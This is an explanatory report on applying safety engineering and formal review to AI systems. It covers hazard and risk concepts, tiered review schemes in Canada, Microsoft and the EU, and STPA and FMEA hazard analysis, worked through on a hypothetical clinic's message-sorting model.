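# Safety engineering and formal review in AI development

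## What it means to build safety in from the start

Safety engineering is the practice of working out how a product could hurt people and changing the product, or the way people use it, before that happens. It developed through work on missiles, aircraft and nuclear plants. AI developers now borrow its methods of analysis and its review gates, which are points where work stops until named people approve continuing. Those people base their decision on evidence the builders have gathered, so most of the effort comes before the review.

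Patients at a hypothetical group of clinics send 10,000 messages a week, 100 of them urgent. A language model sorts the messages into an urgent pile, which clinicians read at once, and a routine pile, which they read within three days. A fifth of the patients write in a second language, and their messages are just as likely to be urgent. If they write as often as everyone else, they send 2,000 messages a week, 20 of them urgent.

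### The basic terms

A *harm* is an injury, loss or unfair treatment that people want to avoid. A patient is harmed if their infection spreads while a message waits. A patient is also harmed if they wait longer than others with the same complaint because of the language of the message, even if the illness passes. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report from the bodies that advise the US government on science, ties harm mainly to bodily injury and to damage to property or the environment. This older engineering definition is too narrow for a system that affects who gets seen first.

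A *hazard* is a state of the system that can lead to harm under bad conditions. For example, a patient's urgent message about pain is a hazard if it is in a clinic's routine pile, even though the patient may also phone or the pain may pass. Safety engineers start from hazards because the clinic can control which pile the message is in but not what happens to the pain.

*Risk* combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. Under the US military standard for system safety, engineers grade both and look up the risk level on a grid. The grid in Rodriguez's 2012 conference presentation, *MIL-STD-882E*, rates a remote chance of a death as "serious" and gives the same rating to a frequent accident that makes someone miss a day or more of work.

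A *safeguard* is any measure in the model, the software or the organisation that prevents or limits a harm. The clinic could add a software rule that puts every message containing "chest pain" in the urgent pile, or have a nurse skim the routine pile each evening. *Residual risk* is the risk that remains once the safeguards are in place. The Air Force Safety Agency's *Air Force System Safety Handbook* (2000) defines it as the accepted risk plus the risk that nobody identified, since the user is exposed to both, though people often take it to mean only the risk they have knowingly accepted. The Pentagon removed the term from its standard in 2012 because, as Rodriguez explains, it had encouraged programmes to "close" a hazard and stop looking for ways to reduce it further. Civilian engineers still use the term, which is harmless as long as nobody treats the remaining risk as settled.

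Safety is a matter of degree. The National Academies call a system safe when its risk is below the level that society tolerates in that setting. They add that engineers cannot set that level alone, because companies, regulators and the public also have a say.

This report distinguishes the *model*, which is the trained network, from the *system*, which is the model with its data, software, users and procedures. Changes to the rest of the system can make errors more or less dangerous even when the model's error rate stays the same. If the clinic cuts the routine wait from three days to four hours, each misplaced message becomes much less dangerous. If managers instead tell staff that the computer has already checked the routine pile, and staff then read it less carefully, the danger increases.

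### Waiting for complaints, or looking ahead

The reactive approach is to release a product, wait for complaints and fix the problems they reveal. Actual use does turn up problems that nobody would have predicted, but someone has to be harmed first, or nearly harmed, and someone has to trace the harm to the system. In the clinic, the harm would often go untraced, because a patient whose urgent message waits three days sees a slow clinic and doesn't know that a model sorted the message. Clinicians, however, see every trivial message marked urgent, and they will complain. A clinic that tuned its model by complaints alone would end up flagging fewer messages, and so missing more of the urgent ones.

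Proactive risk management means looking for hazards and acting on them before they cause harm. It can address harms that no one would report and harms too severe to learn from by experience, but it misses hazards that none of the analysts imagines. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that this limit makes accidents inevitable in technologies whose parts interact in unexpected ways and affect one another quickly, and that extra safety devices only add complexity. For example, at the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as a safety feature broke off and stopped the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted.

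Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, accept the point about added devices but reject the conclusion. Designers can also remove a hazard or simplify the design, and they don't have to foresee every cause of an accident. Ships carry lifeboats even though no one has listed all the ways a ship can sink. Likewise, the nurse who skims the clinic's routine pile has a chance of catching a misplaced message, whatever caused the model's error.

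Timing is another reason to build safety in from the start. Nancy Leveson, an MIT professor of aeronautics and probably the field's best-known theorist, says in *An Introduction to System Safety* (2013) that 70 to 90 percent of the design decisions that affect safety are made in the earliest stages, when a team settles the concept, the requirements and the overall structure. She gives no source for the figure, but the clinic example makes it easy to believe. Somebody chooses two piles instead of three, and three days instead of one, before testing a single message. Once the software and the staff rota assume two piles, a third is hard to add. In MIT News' *Q&A with Nancy Leveson*, she complains that design engineers often receive the hazard analysis only when most or all of the design is complete.

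Cost figures also favour building safety in from the start, though not conclusively. The Air Force Safety Agency puts the contractor's share of the safety programme for the F-14 fighter at about $5 million over ten years, and the cost of 66 safety changes to the same aircraft between 1973 and 1982 at $110 million or more. The F-14 had 5.77 accidents from material failure per 100,000 flight hours, compared with 9.52 for the F-4, which had a somewhat similar mission and no formal safety programme. The agency acknowledges that this does not prove the programme's merit, because the two aircraft also differed in technology, contractors and operating conditions. The F-14 also needed the 66 changes despite its safety programme, so a team that plans for safety early still has to budget for later fixes.

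### Where the discipline comes from

System safety grew out of aviation engineers' dissatisfaction with "fly-fix-fly", their name for the habit of fixing problems only after they appeared. In 1946, Amos Wood and William Stieglitz each presented a paper to the Institute of Aeronautical Sciences calling for safety to be part of the design. Stieglitz wanted manufacturers to build in safety just as they built in stability and structural strength.

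Accidents with ballistic missiles forced engineers to consider building safety in from the start. On the Atlas and Titan programmes of the 1950s, Leveson recounts, each engineer was responsible for the reliability of one component, and nobody was specifically responsible for the safety of the whole system. Four of the 71 Atlas F missiles blew up in their silos during testing within eighteen months of the fleet becoming operational. The Air Force had typically blamed accidents on pilot error, but it couldn't do that with missiles that had no pilots. Investigators traced a large share of the losses to design, operations and management.

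The Minuteman missile then became the first weapon with a formal safety programme in its contract. The Air Force issued a safety specification for missiles in 1962, and by July 1969 it had grown into MIL-STD-882, a standard for all the services. The Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), edition 882E of the standard, sets out eight steps: document the approach, identify the hazards, assess the risk, choose measures against it, reduce it, verify the reduction, accept the risk, and manage it for the rest of the system's life. The Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023) amends that edition. A 2024 briefing at NDIA, the US defence industry's association, reported 62 gaps in the standard that a successor might fill.

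Leveson concludes from this history that safety is a property of whole systems, not of their parts. A valve's reliability is the probability that it will behave as specified, but whether the valve is safe depends on what it is attached to. NASA lost the Mars Polar Lander in 1999 even though, on Leveson's account, every component worked as specified. The problem was the interaction between the landing-leg sensors and the software that shut down the descent engines, so more reliable parts would not have prevented the loss. Engineers who use FMEA, a method that lists how each part can fail, may miss such accidents. Leveson devised STPA to find them by looking for unsafe commands and missing feedback.

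### What machine learning makes harder

Engineers can check a conventional component against its written specification. The National Academies point out that for a learned component, the training examples are the specification, and they can never cover every input. Nobody at a clinic, for example, writes a rule for "my arm has felt heavy since lunch". Engineers can inspect the millions or billions of numbers inside the model, but this only partly shows whether it generalises correctly from its examples, so they have to rely on testing for the rest. Testers have to assume that the unfamiliar inputs they try resemble those the model will receive after release, and they cannot check that assumption beforehand.

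Learned components also make more errors than safety engineers are used to. The National Academies cite a 5 percent error rate as excellent on ImageNet, a standard image recognition test, whereas critical subsystems in conventional engineering can reach failure rates below one in a billion. The first rate is per picture and the second is usually per hour of operation, and image models have improved since 5 percent was a good score. Even so, the committee considers the gap essentially impossible to bridge by statistical learning alone. The rest of the system therefore has to be designed to tolerate the model's errors.

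Breadth of use also complicates a safety argument, which normally begins by naming the conditions a system can handle. A braking controller has one job, but a foundation model, a large model that developers adapt to many tasks, may both draft letters and sort patient messages. The conditions it can handle are defined only implicitly, by its training data. A clinic therefore cannot simply rely on a developer's assurances, because the developer tested the model on a range of tasks and the clinic is building a system for one task.

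The model also changes over time. Where new situations keep arising, the National Academies want operators to run an "outer loop", in which they detect novel cases, collect data on them and retrain. Each retraining produces a model that behaves a little differently, so test results for the old one may not apply to it. A clinic that rents its model from a supplier may not be able to choose when it changes.

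Errors can also fall unevenly. Training usually minimises the average error, which favours common cases at the expense of rare ones. An imaging system trained on a university hospital's patients often does worse at hospitals serving veterans or rural areas. At the clinic, a model could catch 95 of the 100 urgent messages, with all five misses among the 20 from second-language patients. Their *miss rate*, the share of true cases that the system fails to flag, would then be 25 percent, while everyone else's would be zero.

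The National Academies committee's main finding is that machine-learning researchers and safety engineers have different methods, standards and cultures, and hardly talk to each other. Some safety standards forbid certain uses of machine learning outright, while machine-learning researchers, in the committee's view, appear ready to enter dangerous fields without examining all the risks. The committee was thinking mainly of cars, robots and cameras, so its error figures can't be used to judge how well a language model reads patients' messages, but its finding about the two groups applies more broadly.

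### From idea to retirement

Engineers often draw the life of a safety-critical system as a V that runs down through requirements and design, then up through testing. A newer diagram is a loop in which development and operation inform each other. AI developers need to settle requirements before building, as in the V, and they need the loop because the system will change. For the clinic, the stages could run as follows.

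| Stage | Work | Review |
|---|---|---|
| Idea | State who will use the sorter, for what, and whom it could harm | Gate: is it worth pursuing, and how much review does it need? |
| Analysis and design | Search for hazards, choose safeguards, and open a hazard log that links each hazard to its safeguards, tests and owner | Gate: approve the design and the acceptance criteria, the results the system must reach |
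| Building | Gather data, adapt the model, write the software, train staff | No new gate, but a change of design goes back to the design gate |
| Testing | Compare results with the criteria, with separate figures for second-language patients | Gate before any trial on live messages |
| Release | Assemble the safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for this use | Gate: approve, refuse or attach conditions |
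| Operation | Watch for misses, complaints and incidents | Scheduled reviews, and one after any serious incident |
| Change | Assess each new model, new use or new group of patients | Gate, in proportion to the change |
| Retirement | Move the work elsewhere and keep the records | Check that no messages fall between the old process and the new |

The team that tests an AI system should be separate from the team that builds it. The National Academies want the testers to draw up their own data requirements and collect their own test data, since testers who use the builders' data are likely to miss the same problems the builders did.

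Under the Pentagon's older concept of residual risk, officials accepted the risk at one point, much like a single review before release. Since March 2007, Rodriguez reports, an official has had to accept the risk before any exposure of people, equipment or the environment to a known hazard, including during tests and demonstrations. Companies that train the most capable AI models face the same question of when to review risk in internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company that made it, often before release. A single release review would take less work than four or five reviews, but the company's staff may have been using the model for weeks by the time it happens.

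## Deciding how much review a system needs

A full review can take months, and most AI projects don't need one. Organisations therefore start with *intake*, in which a team that wants to build or buy a system registers it and answers questions that determine how much review it needs. A tool that summarises news articles may go ahead once the team has answered the questions, while one that helps decide who gets a disability benefit may need outside experts to review it and a senior official to sign off.

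Putting a project in too low a review tier is worse than putting it in too high a tier, because the project then skips the reviews that could have exposed the mistake. A team whose project is placed too high loses time and will complain about it.

Intake also misses any project that nobody registers, so the rules on who must register need to be broad. Canada's federal rules apply to about 97 institutions and cover any technology, from a simple set of rules to a language model, that assists or replaces human judgement in a decision about someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. Under the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a system counts even if it only gives a score or a summary to the officer who decides. The rules cover a program that sorts applications by complexity using machine-generated criteria, but not one that forwards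 emails by keyword. They exempt laboratory experiments but not pilots that affect real clients.

### Canada's scored questionnaire

The official in charge of the programme, normally an assistant deputy minister, must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publish it before the system goes into use. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, last updated in May 2026, has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points. Data accounts for 55 of these points and impact, such as effects on rights, health and income, for 52. The remaining 62 cover the project, the system, the algorithm and the type of decision. Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, concern safeguards. Earning at least 80 percent of the safeguard points reduces a team's risk score by 15 percent. The final score, as a percentage of the maximum, determines which of four levels the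 project is assigned.

The table shows some of the requirements for each level under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* as it stood in April 2024.

| Level | Score | Outside experts | Final decision | Approval to operate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I, little or no impact | 0–25% | None | The system may make it | None |
| II, moderate | 26–50% | At least one | The system may make it | None |
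| III, high | 51–75% | At least one | A human makes it | Deputy head, the department's top official |
| IV, very high | 76–100% | At least two | A human makes it | Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

The government has since amended the directive. *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (Government of Canada, 2024) proposed, among other changes, approval by the assistant deputy minister at levels I and II.

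Suppose the clinics in the running example belonged to a federal department, and their message sorter scored 40 of the 52 impact points and 55 of the other 117. Its total of 95 is 56 percent of the maximum, which puts it at level III. If the team earned 62 of the 77 safeguard points, the deduction would lower the total to about 81, or 48 percent, which is level II. The clinics would no longer need a human to make the final decision or the deputy head to approve the system. But the team could earn many of the safeguard points through consultations, audit trails and privacy measures, which would not help a patient whose message was put in the wrong pile.

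Adding up points also lets a low score in one area offset a high score in another. A system with the maximum 52 points for impact and no points elsewhere would score 31 percent and fall in level II. Few real systems would score like that, because those with serious effects tend to use sensitive data too.

It is harder to defend the secretariat's instruction that teams pick the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer. A clinic that had never checked how its sorter handles second-language patients could get a lower score than one that had checked and found a problem. It would be safer to give unknown answers the highest score until the team finds out.

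Outside experts provide some protection against wrong answers on the form. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* (2025), they first check the form and confirm the project's level, and they continue only once the department has dealt with any discrepancies. But only projects at level II or above get a peer review, so a project that a department wrongly scores at level I escapes the check. Publishing the forms helps because anyone can read them and object, provided that departments fill them in. Early in the scheme, Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government* cited a newspaper report that only one assessment had been submitted, by the Treasury Board itself.

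### Microsoft's sensitive uses

Microsoft employees answer a few factual questions about a new generative AI product, and software then directs them to the requirements that apply to it. Microsoft received nearly 2,500 such cases between July 2025 and June 2026, according to its *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026*.

A project also needs a Sensitive Uses review if a foreseeable use or misuse could have a consequential impact on someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause significant physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. Any one of these is enough to trigger the review, whereas in Canada's total, harmless data can offset a danger to health.

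Microsoft's central Office of Responsible AI runs these reviews and advises the product teams. It also defines a category of "restricted uses", according to Microsoft's filing under the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. When Microsoft deploys another company's AI application, it prohibits restricted uses and sends sensitive ones to review.

The Sensitive Uses team has handled more than 1,900 submissions since 2019, over 450 of them in the year to June 2026. More than 30 percent of that year's cases involved agents or other autonomous features. Nearly 30 percent were systems built for particular customers, and about a fifth of those, roughly 28 projects, were in healthcare and life sciences.

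Microsoft breaks these figures down by type of project, not by outcome, so they can't be used to work out how often a review stopped or changed anything. The case studies give some idea. For Copilot Health, a service that answers users' health questions, reviewers and the product team identified the risk that users leave out important details, such as a recent long-haul flight when asking about calf pain. The team designed the product to ask follow-up questions. Microsoft has also said that it declined to build and deploy some applications, according to Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech*.

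### The EU's fundamental rights impact assessment

In Canada, the assessment determines how much review a system needs. Under the EU AI Act, whose duties for high-risk systems do not yet apply, a system is classified before it is assessed. A different organisation also does the classifying, namely the provider, the company that develops the system. The Act treats specified uses in eight areas, including education, employment, essential services and law enforcement, as high-risk. The provider can claim an exemption if the system doesn't materially influence decisions, for instance because it performs only "a narrow procedural task" or a preparatory one, but not if the system profiles people. The provider decides for itself whether the exemption applies, documents that decision and registers the system in an EU database.

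The organisation that uses a high-risk system, the deployer, may then have to assess its effect on people's rights. *Fundamental rights impact assessment for high-risk AI systems*, Article 27 of the Act, places this duty on public bodies and on private companies that provide public services, except for systems used in critical infrastructure. It also covers companies that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance. Before first using the system, the deployer must describe:

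- the process in which it will use the system
- how long and how often it will use it
- which groups of people the system is likely to affect
- the specific risks of harm to those groups
- how humans will oversee the system
- what it will do if harm occurs, including how people can complain

The article requires the deployer to send the results to the market surveillance authority, which regulates such products, but not to wait for permission. The deployer updates the results when circumstances change, and they don't include a score. The questions are closer to a safety review than Canada's are, because the deployer must name particular harms to particular people. But if the provider wrongly claims the exemption, the deployer may not realise that it still has a legal duty to answer them.

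Organisations outside these schemes can use ISO/IEC 42005, an international standard published in 2025. It gives guidance on when to run an impact assessment, who is responsible for it, who approves it, and how to record benefits, harms and foreseeable misuse. It doesn't define tiers, and it advises organisations to set their own thresholds for sensitive and restricted uses, which is the hardest part of designing a tiering scheme.

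### Choosing how to sort

Canada and the EU sort systems mainly by use, because the same language model may draft letters in one office and decide which patients wait in another. Sorting by use works badly for a general-purpose agent, which has no single use. Microsoft sent Copilot Cowork, an agent that can send emails and manage calendars, to a Sensitive Uses review because of its agentic capabilities, although these are not among the review's three triggers. Frontier laboratories tie some reviews to capability thresholds. Such thresholds suit developers, who can test a model's capabilities before anyone has chosen a use for it, but they suit clinics less well, because even a crude keyword filter is dangerous if it decides which patients wait three days.

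Self-assessment takes few resources, and the team knows its system best, but it also has a deadline and may not understand the risk categories. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) studied how people in five high-risk areas classify and assess their systems. It conducted 38 interviews in Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden, according to Agence Europe's *European Union Agency for Fundamental Rights calls for better assessment of impact*. FRA's *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that people who worked with the same system sometimes disagreed about whether it was high-risk. One interviewee thought a system wasn't high-risk because it processed no personal data, which is not the AI Act's test. Another argued that safeguards had already ruled out the risks, but the purpose of the review is to find out whether the safeguards work.

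FRA interviewed providers and deployers between summer 2024 and early 2025 and found that none of them assessed risks to fundamental rights in a structured way. The EU had not yet issued guidance on classification, so some of the confusion may have cleared since. appliedAI's *Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* (2023), which applied the draft Act to real company cases, also found classification uncertain. FRA did not examine completed forms, so its findings can't show how often teams misclassify their systems. For a firmer test, a second team could score the projects in Canada's published assessments without seeing the first team's answers.

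Someone independent who assigns review tiers sees many projects and can treat similar ones alike, but still depends on what each team discloses. With thousands of projects a year, the best compromise is probably for teams to report facts and for someone else, or a fixed rule, to assign the tier. A factual question such as "How long can a message wait before a person reads it?" is harder to fudge than a judgment such as "Does the system materially influence the outcome?" Independent staff can check a sample of projects, including some in the lowest tier.

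Fixed triggers make results predictable and leave less room for pressure from a project's sponsors, but any list of triggers goes out of date. In 2025 Microsoft started a separate programme to examine capabilities that its formal policies might not yet cover, such as memory and the ability to operate a computer. Judgement works better for new capabilities like these, but it leads to the disagreements FRA found. An organisation can get most of the benefit of both by using triggers to set the minimum tier and judgement only to raise it.

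### How sorting goes wrong

A team can stay under a threshold by describing one system as several small ones. The clinic could register one program that picks out symptoms, another that scores each message, and a third that sorts messages by score. None of them appears to make a decision, but together they determine who waits. This can happen unintentionally. The provider of a system that assesses young children's reading told FRA that the system performed a narrow procedural task within a larger system. Canada's rule that any contribution to a decision counts prevents much of this. Intake staff can prevent more of it by asking for the whole path from input to outcome and rating that.

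Reuse is easier to miss, because there may be no new project to register. Suppose the clinic buys its sorter to separate billing questions from appointment requests, and rightly puts it in a low tier. A year later, a manager adds an "urgent" category. The software has barely changed, but its errors can now injure someone. Canadian departments must reassess a system when they change the group of people it affects or use it for another service, but not for a security patch or minor retraining. This rule works only if the intake record states the approved purpose and someone notices when staff go beyond it.

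Teams also fill in forms after they have fixed the design. By then a high score puts months of work at risk, and changing the answers is easier than changing the design. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat wants the form completed at the start of design and again before the system goes into use. This is sensible because, as Leveson points out, teams make most safety-related design decisions early. But the early form has the most unknown answers, which lower the score, so a project may start at level II and reach level III only once the software exists. The EU assessment can come later still, because a public body may carry it out on a product it has already bought.

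### Sorting the clinic's system

The message sorter belongs in a high tier, equivalent to level III in Canada. At a miss rate of 5 percent, it would delay 260 urgent messages a year. If even one in a hundred of those delays caused lasting injury, two or three patients would be injured each year. Those patients wouldn't know that a model had sorted their messages, so they couldn't challenge the result, and the misses might fall mostly on patients writing in a second language. The top tier would be excessive, because Canada reserves it for decisions whose effects are often irreversible. Most delays would do no permanent harm, and patients can still phone.

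Microsoft's triggers give the same result more directly, since the company's example of a consequential impact is a system that prioritises access to healthcare. EU law is less clear. The Act's list includes emergency patient triage, and lawyers could dispute whether a clinic's inbox qualifies. If it does, the provider would struggle to claim the exemption, because using personal data to estimate how ill someone is looks very much like profiling.

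The model's sorting determines who waits three days, and the wait causes the harm. This is true even if, as the project team may object, clinicians make every medical decision. For the same reason, the clinic shouldn't count a clinician's eventual reading of the message as the human decision that level III requires. Someone has to look at the routine pile much sooner, as the nurse who skims it each evening would.

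At this level, the clinic needs at least one outside expert and approval from the head of the whole group, not just from the project's manager. The team might ask for a lower tier by promising to read routine messages within four hours. The clinic should refuse until its records show that staff keep to that limit, including at weekends.

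## Finding what could go wrong before the system is built

Because the message sorter is in a high review tier, the clinic's project team has to work out how the sorter could delay an urgent message. The team should do this before anyone writes the software, while the design is still easy to change. Engineers call this *hazard analysis*, a structured search for the ways a system could become unsafe. Researchers who want AI developers to borrow from safety engineering have mostly looked at Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) and Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA).

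### STPA on the message sorter

Analysts begin an STPA with *losses*, the outcomes that the people involved are not willing to accept. The clinic could name two:

- L1: a patient dies or suffers lasting injury because a message waited
- L2: patients wait longer because of the language they write in

The analysts then name the hazards that could lead to those losses:

- H1: an urgent message sits unread for longer than is safe (L1)
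- H2: urgent messages from second-language patients sit unread for longer than other patients' (L1, L2)

Mylius explains in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) that a hazard can be inverted into a rule the system must obey. For the clinic, the rule is that no urgent message may sit unread for longer than is safe. The clinic then has to specify that limit, and may discover that nobody has set one.

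Next, the analysts draw a diagram of who commands whom and who informs whom. A *controller* can be a person, a team or a program. The clinic's diagram, written as a table, might look like this.

| Controller | Commands | What the controller learns |
|---|---|---|
| Manager | Sets how readily the sorter marks messages urgent; can switch it off | The size of each pile; clinicians' complaints |
| Sorter | Puts each message in the urgent or routine pile | Nothing about how its choices turned out |
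| Evening nurse | Moves misplaced messages to the urgent pile | The text of the routine messages |
| Clinician | Replies to the patient or calls them in | The message and the patient's answer |

The right-hand column already has a gap. A clinician who opens an urgent message three days late will deal with the patient but has nowhere to record the sorter's mistake, so the manager hears only about trivial messages wrongly put in the urgent pile. Gaps like this seem to be common. *The Evolution of SRE at Google* (Falzone and Treynor Sloss, 2024) reports that the company's engineers often understand feedback paths less well than command paths.

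The analysts then ask how each command could cause a hazard if the controller doesn't give it, gives it wrongly, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or keeps it up for too long or too short a time. The next table shows this analysis for one command from the sorter and one from the manager.

| | Sorter: "put this message in the urgent pile" | Manager: "switch the sorter off" |
|---|---|---|
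| Not given | An urgent message stays in the routine pile | The manager leaves the sorter on although it is missing more messages |
| Wrongly given | Appointment requests fill the urgent pile and clinicians fall behind | The manager switches it off when no staff are free to sort by hand |
| Wrong time or order | The sorter runs only at night, so a morning message waits all day | The manager waits for the monthly meeting |
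| Wrong duration | The urgent mark disappears when anyone opens the message, even if nobody acts on it | The manager switches it on again before the supplier has fixed the fault |

Each entry is called an *unsafe control action*. At this stage the analysts record which hazard each entry leads to, but they don't ask how likely it is or whether a safeguard already prevents it. The entries about the manager aren't errors by the model, so a team that tested only the model would miss them.

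Finally, the analysts trace causes. Falzone and Treynor Sloss give four places to look: the controller's own behaviour, the information it receives, the path its command takes, and the behaviour of whatever it commands. Suppose an urgent message stays in the routine pile. The explanation could be any of these:

- The sorter misjudges the message, because its training examples included few from second-language patients.
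- A translation program leaves out "tight chest" before the sorter sees the text.
- The sorter marks the message urgent, but the messaging software loses the mark.
- The mark arrives, but the inbox lists messages by date and clinicians don't notice it.

*System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA)* (Thomas, 2019) uses a 2008 aircraft accident in South Carolina to illustrate a command that had no effect. A tyre on a Learjet 60 exploded during take-off and damaged sensors on the landing gear. The computer then had incorrect information and did not carry out the pilots' commands for reverse thrust.

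A 2021 outage at Google began when wrong information reached a program that reduces the computing quota of any service that consistently uses less than its allowance. The program received a usage figure for one critical service that was far too low and, working as designed, calculated a quota below what the service needed. Engineers had added a delay of several weeks so that someone could step in if a quota was wrong, but no one received notice that the cut was pending. Falzone and Treynor Sloss point out that the system was in a hazardous state for all those weeks, which was plenty of time to prevent the outage. The clinic's three-day wait similarly gives staff a chance to rescue a misplaced message if they check for it.

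### FMEA on the message sorter

In an FMEA, analysts start from the parts of a system or the steps of a process and list the ways each could fail. The steps in the clinic's software are receiving a message, translating it if necessary, sorting it and displaying it to a clinician. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond the ML Model*, considered whether a step might fail completely, work only partly, do too much or do something unintended.

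The analysts then score each failure from 1 to 10 on three scales. Severity is how bad the effect would be, and occurrence is how likely the cause is. Despite its name, a detection score of 10 means that staff would be least likely to catch the failure. The analysts multiply the three scores to get the *risk priority number*. The detection scale is easy to reverse by mistake, and *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022) printed it backwards, which would give the highest priority to failures that staff nearly always catch.

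| Step | Failure | Effect | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translate | The translation leaves out a symptom | The patient waits with a serious illness | 8 | 3 | 7 | 168 |
| Sort | A message describing a heart attack goes in the routine pile | The patient may die | 10 | 2 | 3 | 60 |
| Display | The same message appears twice | Two clinicians answer one patient | 3 | 4 | 5 | 60 |

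The missed heart attack and the duplicate message both score 60, though the first can kill a patient and the second wastes a few minutes. Such ties are easy to produce, because twenty-four combinations of scores multiply to 60, with severities from 1 to 10. If the evening nurse gets slightly better at spotting misplaced messages, and the missed heart attack's detection score improves from 3 to 2, its total drops to 40 and it ranks below the duplicate message.

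The scores are only rankings. A severity of 10 is worse than a severity of 5, but not necessarily twice as bad, so multiplying the scores doesn't produce a real measurement. A failure that could kill someone can also get a low product because it is unlikely, much as harmless data can offset a danger to health in Canada's questionnaire. The clinic should look at severity first and discuss every failure that could kill or permanently injure someone, whatever its product. It can then use the product to roughly rank the remaining failures.

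### Choosing a method

The clinic should start with STPA. Rismani and colleagues recommend beginning it earlier than FMEA, because interactions between a system's parts are usually harder to change than the parts themselves. STPA needs someone who can see the whole system, whereas people who know one process well can do an FMEA of that process.

FMEA is weaker on problems that arise when every part works. An analyst going through the clinic's software step by step would probably find the faulty translation but miss that the manager hears only one kind of complaint, because no step has failed. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) set FMEA aside for this reason in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, their study of AI coding agents at work inside a laboratory. The clinic's team could still apply FMEA to the translation program and the messaging software once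 STPA has shown that both matter.

Brainstorming is quicker than either method, and receptionists and patients can take part without learning any notation. They may know that many elderly patients have a relative write for them. But people stop brainstorming when they run out of ideas, and they may still have missed many hazards. Brainstorming combines well with STPA. At SREcon (2025), a conference for engineers who keep online services running, a Google workshop began with participants brainstorming why staff might fail to undo a faulty release, then introduced STPA. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026), the researchers asked participants only to help map the system, because the full method is complex, and then used the map in their own STPA.

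In *red-teaming*, people deliberately try to make a system fail. Most of this work has to wait until there is a system to attack, but a clinic that rents a model can attack the model before building anything around it. Testers could write as patients who play down their symptoms, or who mention chest pain in the last line of a message about a repeat prescription. They may find behaviour that no one could have predicted from a diagram. But each discovery is a single example, and the team still has to work out which unsafe command it leads to and what else could cause that command.

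### The hazard log

All these findings go into the hazard log. One entry for the clinic might read as follows.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazards | H1 and H2 |
| Unsafe command | The sorter leaves an urgent message in the routine pile |
| Cause | The translation program leaves out a symptom |
| Source | STPA, cause-tracing step; FMEA of the translation step |
| Worst outcome | Death |
| Safeguard | To be chosen before the design gate |
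| Test | Urgent messages in patients' own languages, sent through the whole system |
| Owner | Head of nursing |
| Status | Open |

STPA and FMEA both found the faulty translation, so it gets one entry in the log with two sources. The lost urgent mark gets a separate entry even though it leads to the same hazard, because a better translation program wouldn't prevent it. The log should also include findings the team decides not to act on, with the reason. Otherwise someone will raise them again in a year, or assume nobody thought of them.

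Because each log entry links a cause to a test, staff can tell which tests to repeat when something changes. If the supplier replaces the translation program, for example, they can search for every entry that depends on it. Rismani and colleagues also want teams to update their analyses after unexpected failures and near misses. An entry can stay open for as long as the system runs, so teams can avoid the habit of "closing" hazards, which the Pentagon came to regret.

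The owner should be a named person or post. In Rismani and colleagues' 2022 interviews, a product manager couldn't say whether the research team or the product managers should check that a test dataset was representative. When responsibility is that unclear, each group can reasonably assume the other is doing the check.

### What happened when people tried these methods

The best-known trial in the software industry is a pilot at Google, which Tim Falzone and John Thomas described in *STPA at Google* (2021). By Mylius's account, two engineers worked part-time for five months on the reliability of a service. The defects they found would probably have led Google to prevent at least four major incidents if it had done the analysis at the start. This is encouraging for so little work, but the judgement was made in hindsight. A defect looks much more important once it has caused an outage, and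 the engineers couldn't know whether managers would have fixed it in time.

Google has since analysed some of its most complex systems. Falzone and Treynor Sloss report that each analysis took engineer-weeks and that the analyses together found hundreds of scenarios, which Google addressed with quick fixes and longer-term redesign. They don't say how many of the scenarios would have caused an outage. Falzone co-wrote both accounts, so this is largely the view of people who run the programme. The results also come from computing services, where engineers can measure outages precisely, so a clinic can't assume it would do as well with delayed diagnoses.

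A 2023 study by Rismani and colleagues is closer to the clinic's problem because it covers a product built around a generative model. The researchers looked at three stages of a text-to-image system: preparing the training data, combining the image model with filters, and a filmmaker's use of the finished tool. Their information came from workshops with 15 artists and interviews with eight people who developed, evaluated or managed such systems. The lead author then did an FMEA and an STPA for each stage, spending 10 to 12 hours on each analysis.

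The FMEAs identified 47 failures and the STPAs 47 unsafe commands. With both methods, the researchers found that a filter meant to remove non-English text might also remove new English words, or words used mainly by particular social groups. Artists from those groups might then find that the tool didn't understand them. The researchers knew of no earlier discussion of this problem. Only STPA showed that the team responsible for ethical requirements might deliver them too late for the product team to build the filters.

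The equal totals don't mean the methods are equally good, because the same person applied both to the same material and the lists were not meant to be complete. Nobody checked how many of the failures occurred in a real product, and none of the authors had ten years' experience in safety engineering. The study does show that outsiders can find plausible, specific problems in a few days without knowing how the model works inside. Most organisations that buy a model also lack that knowledge.

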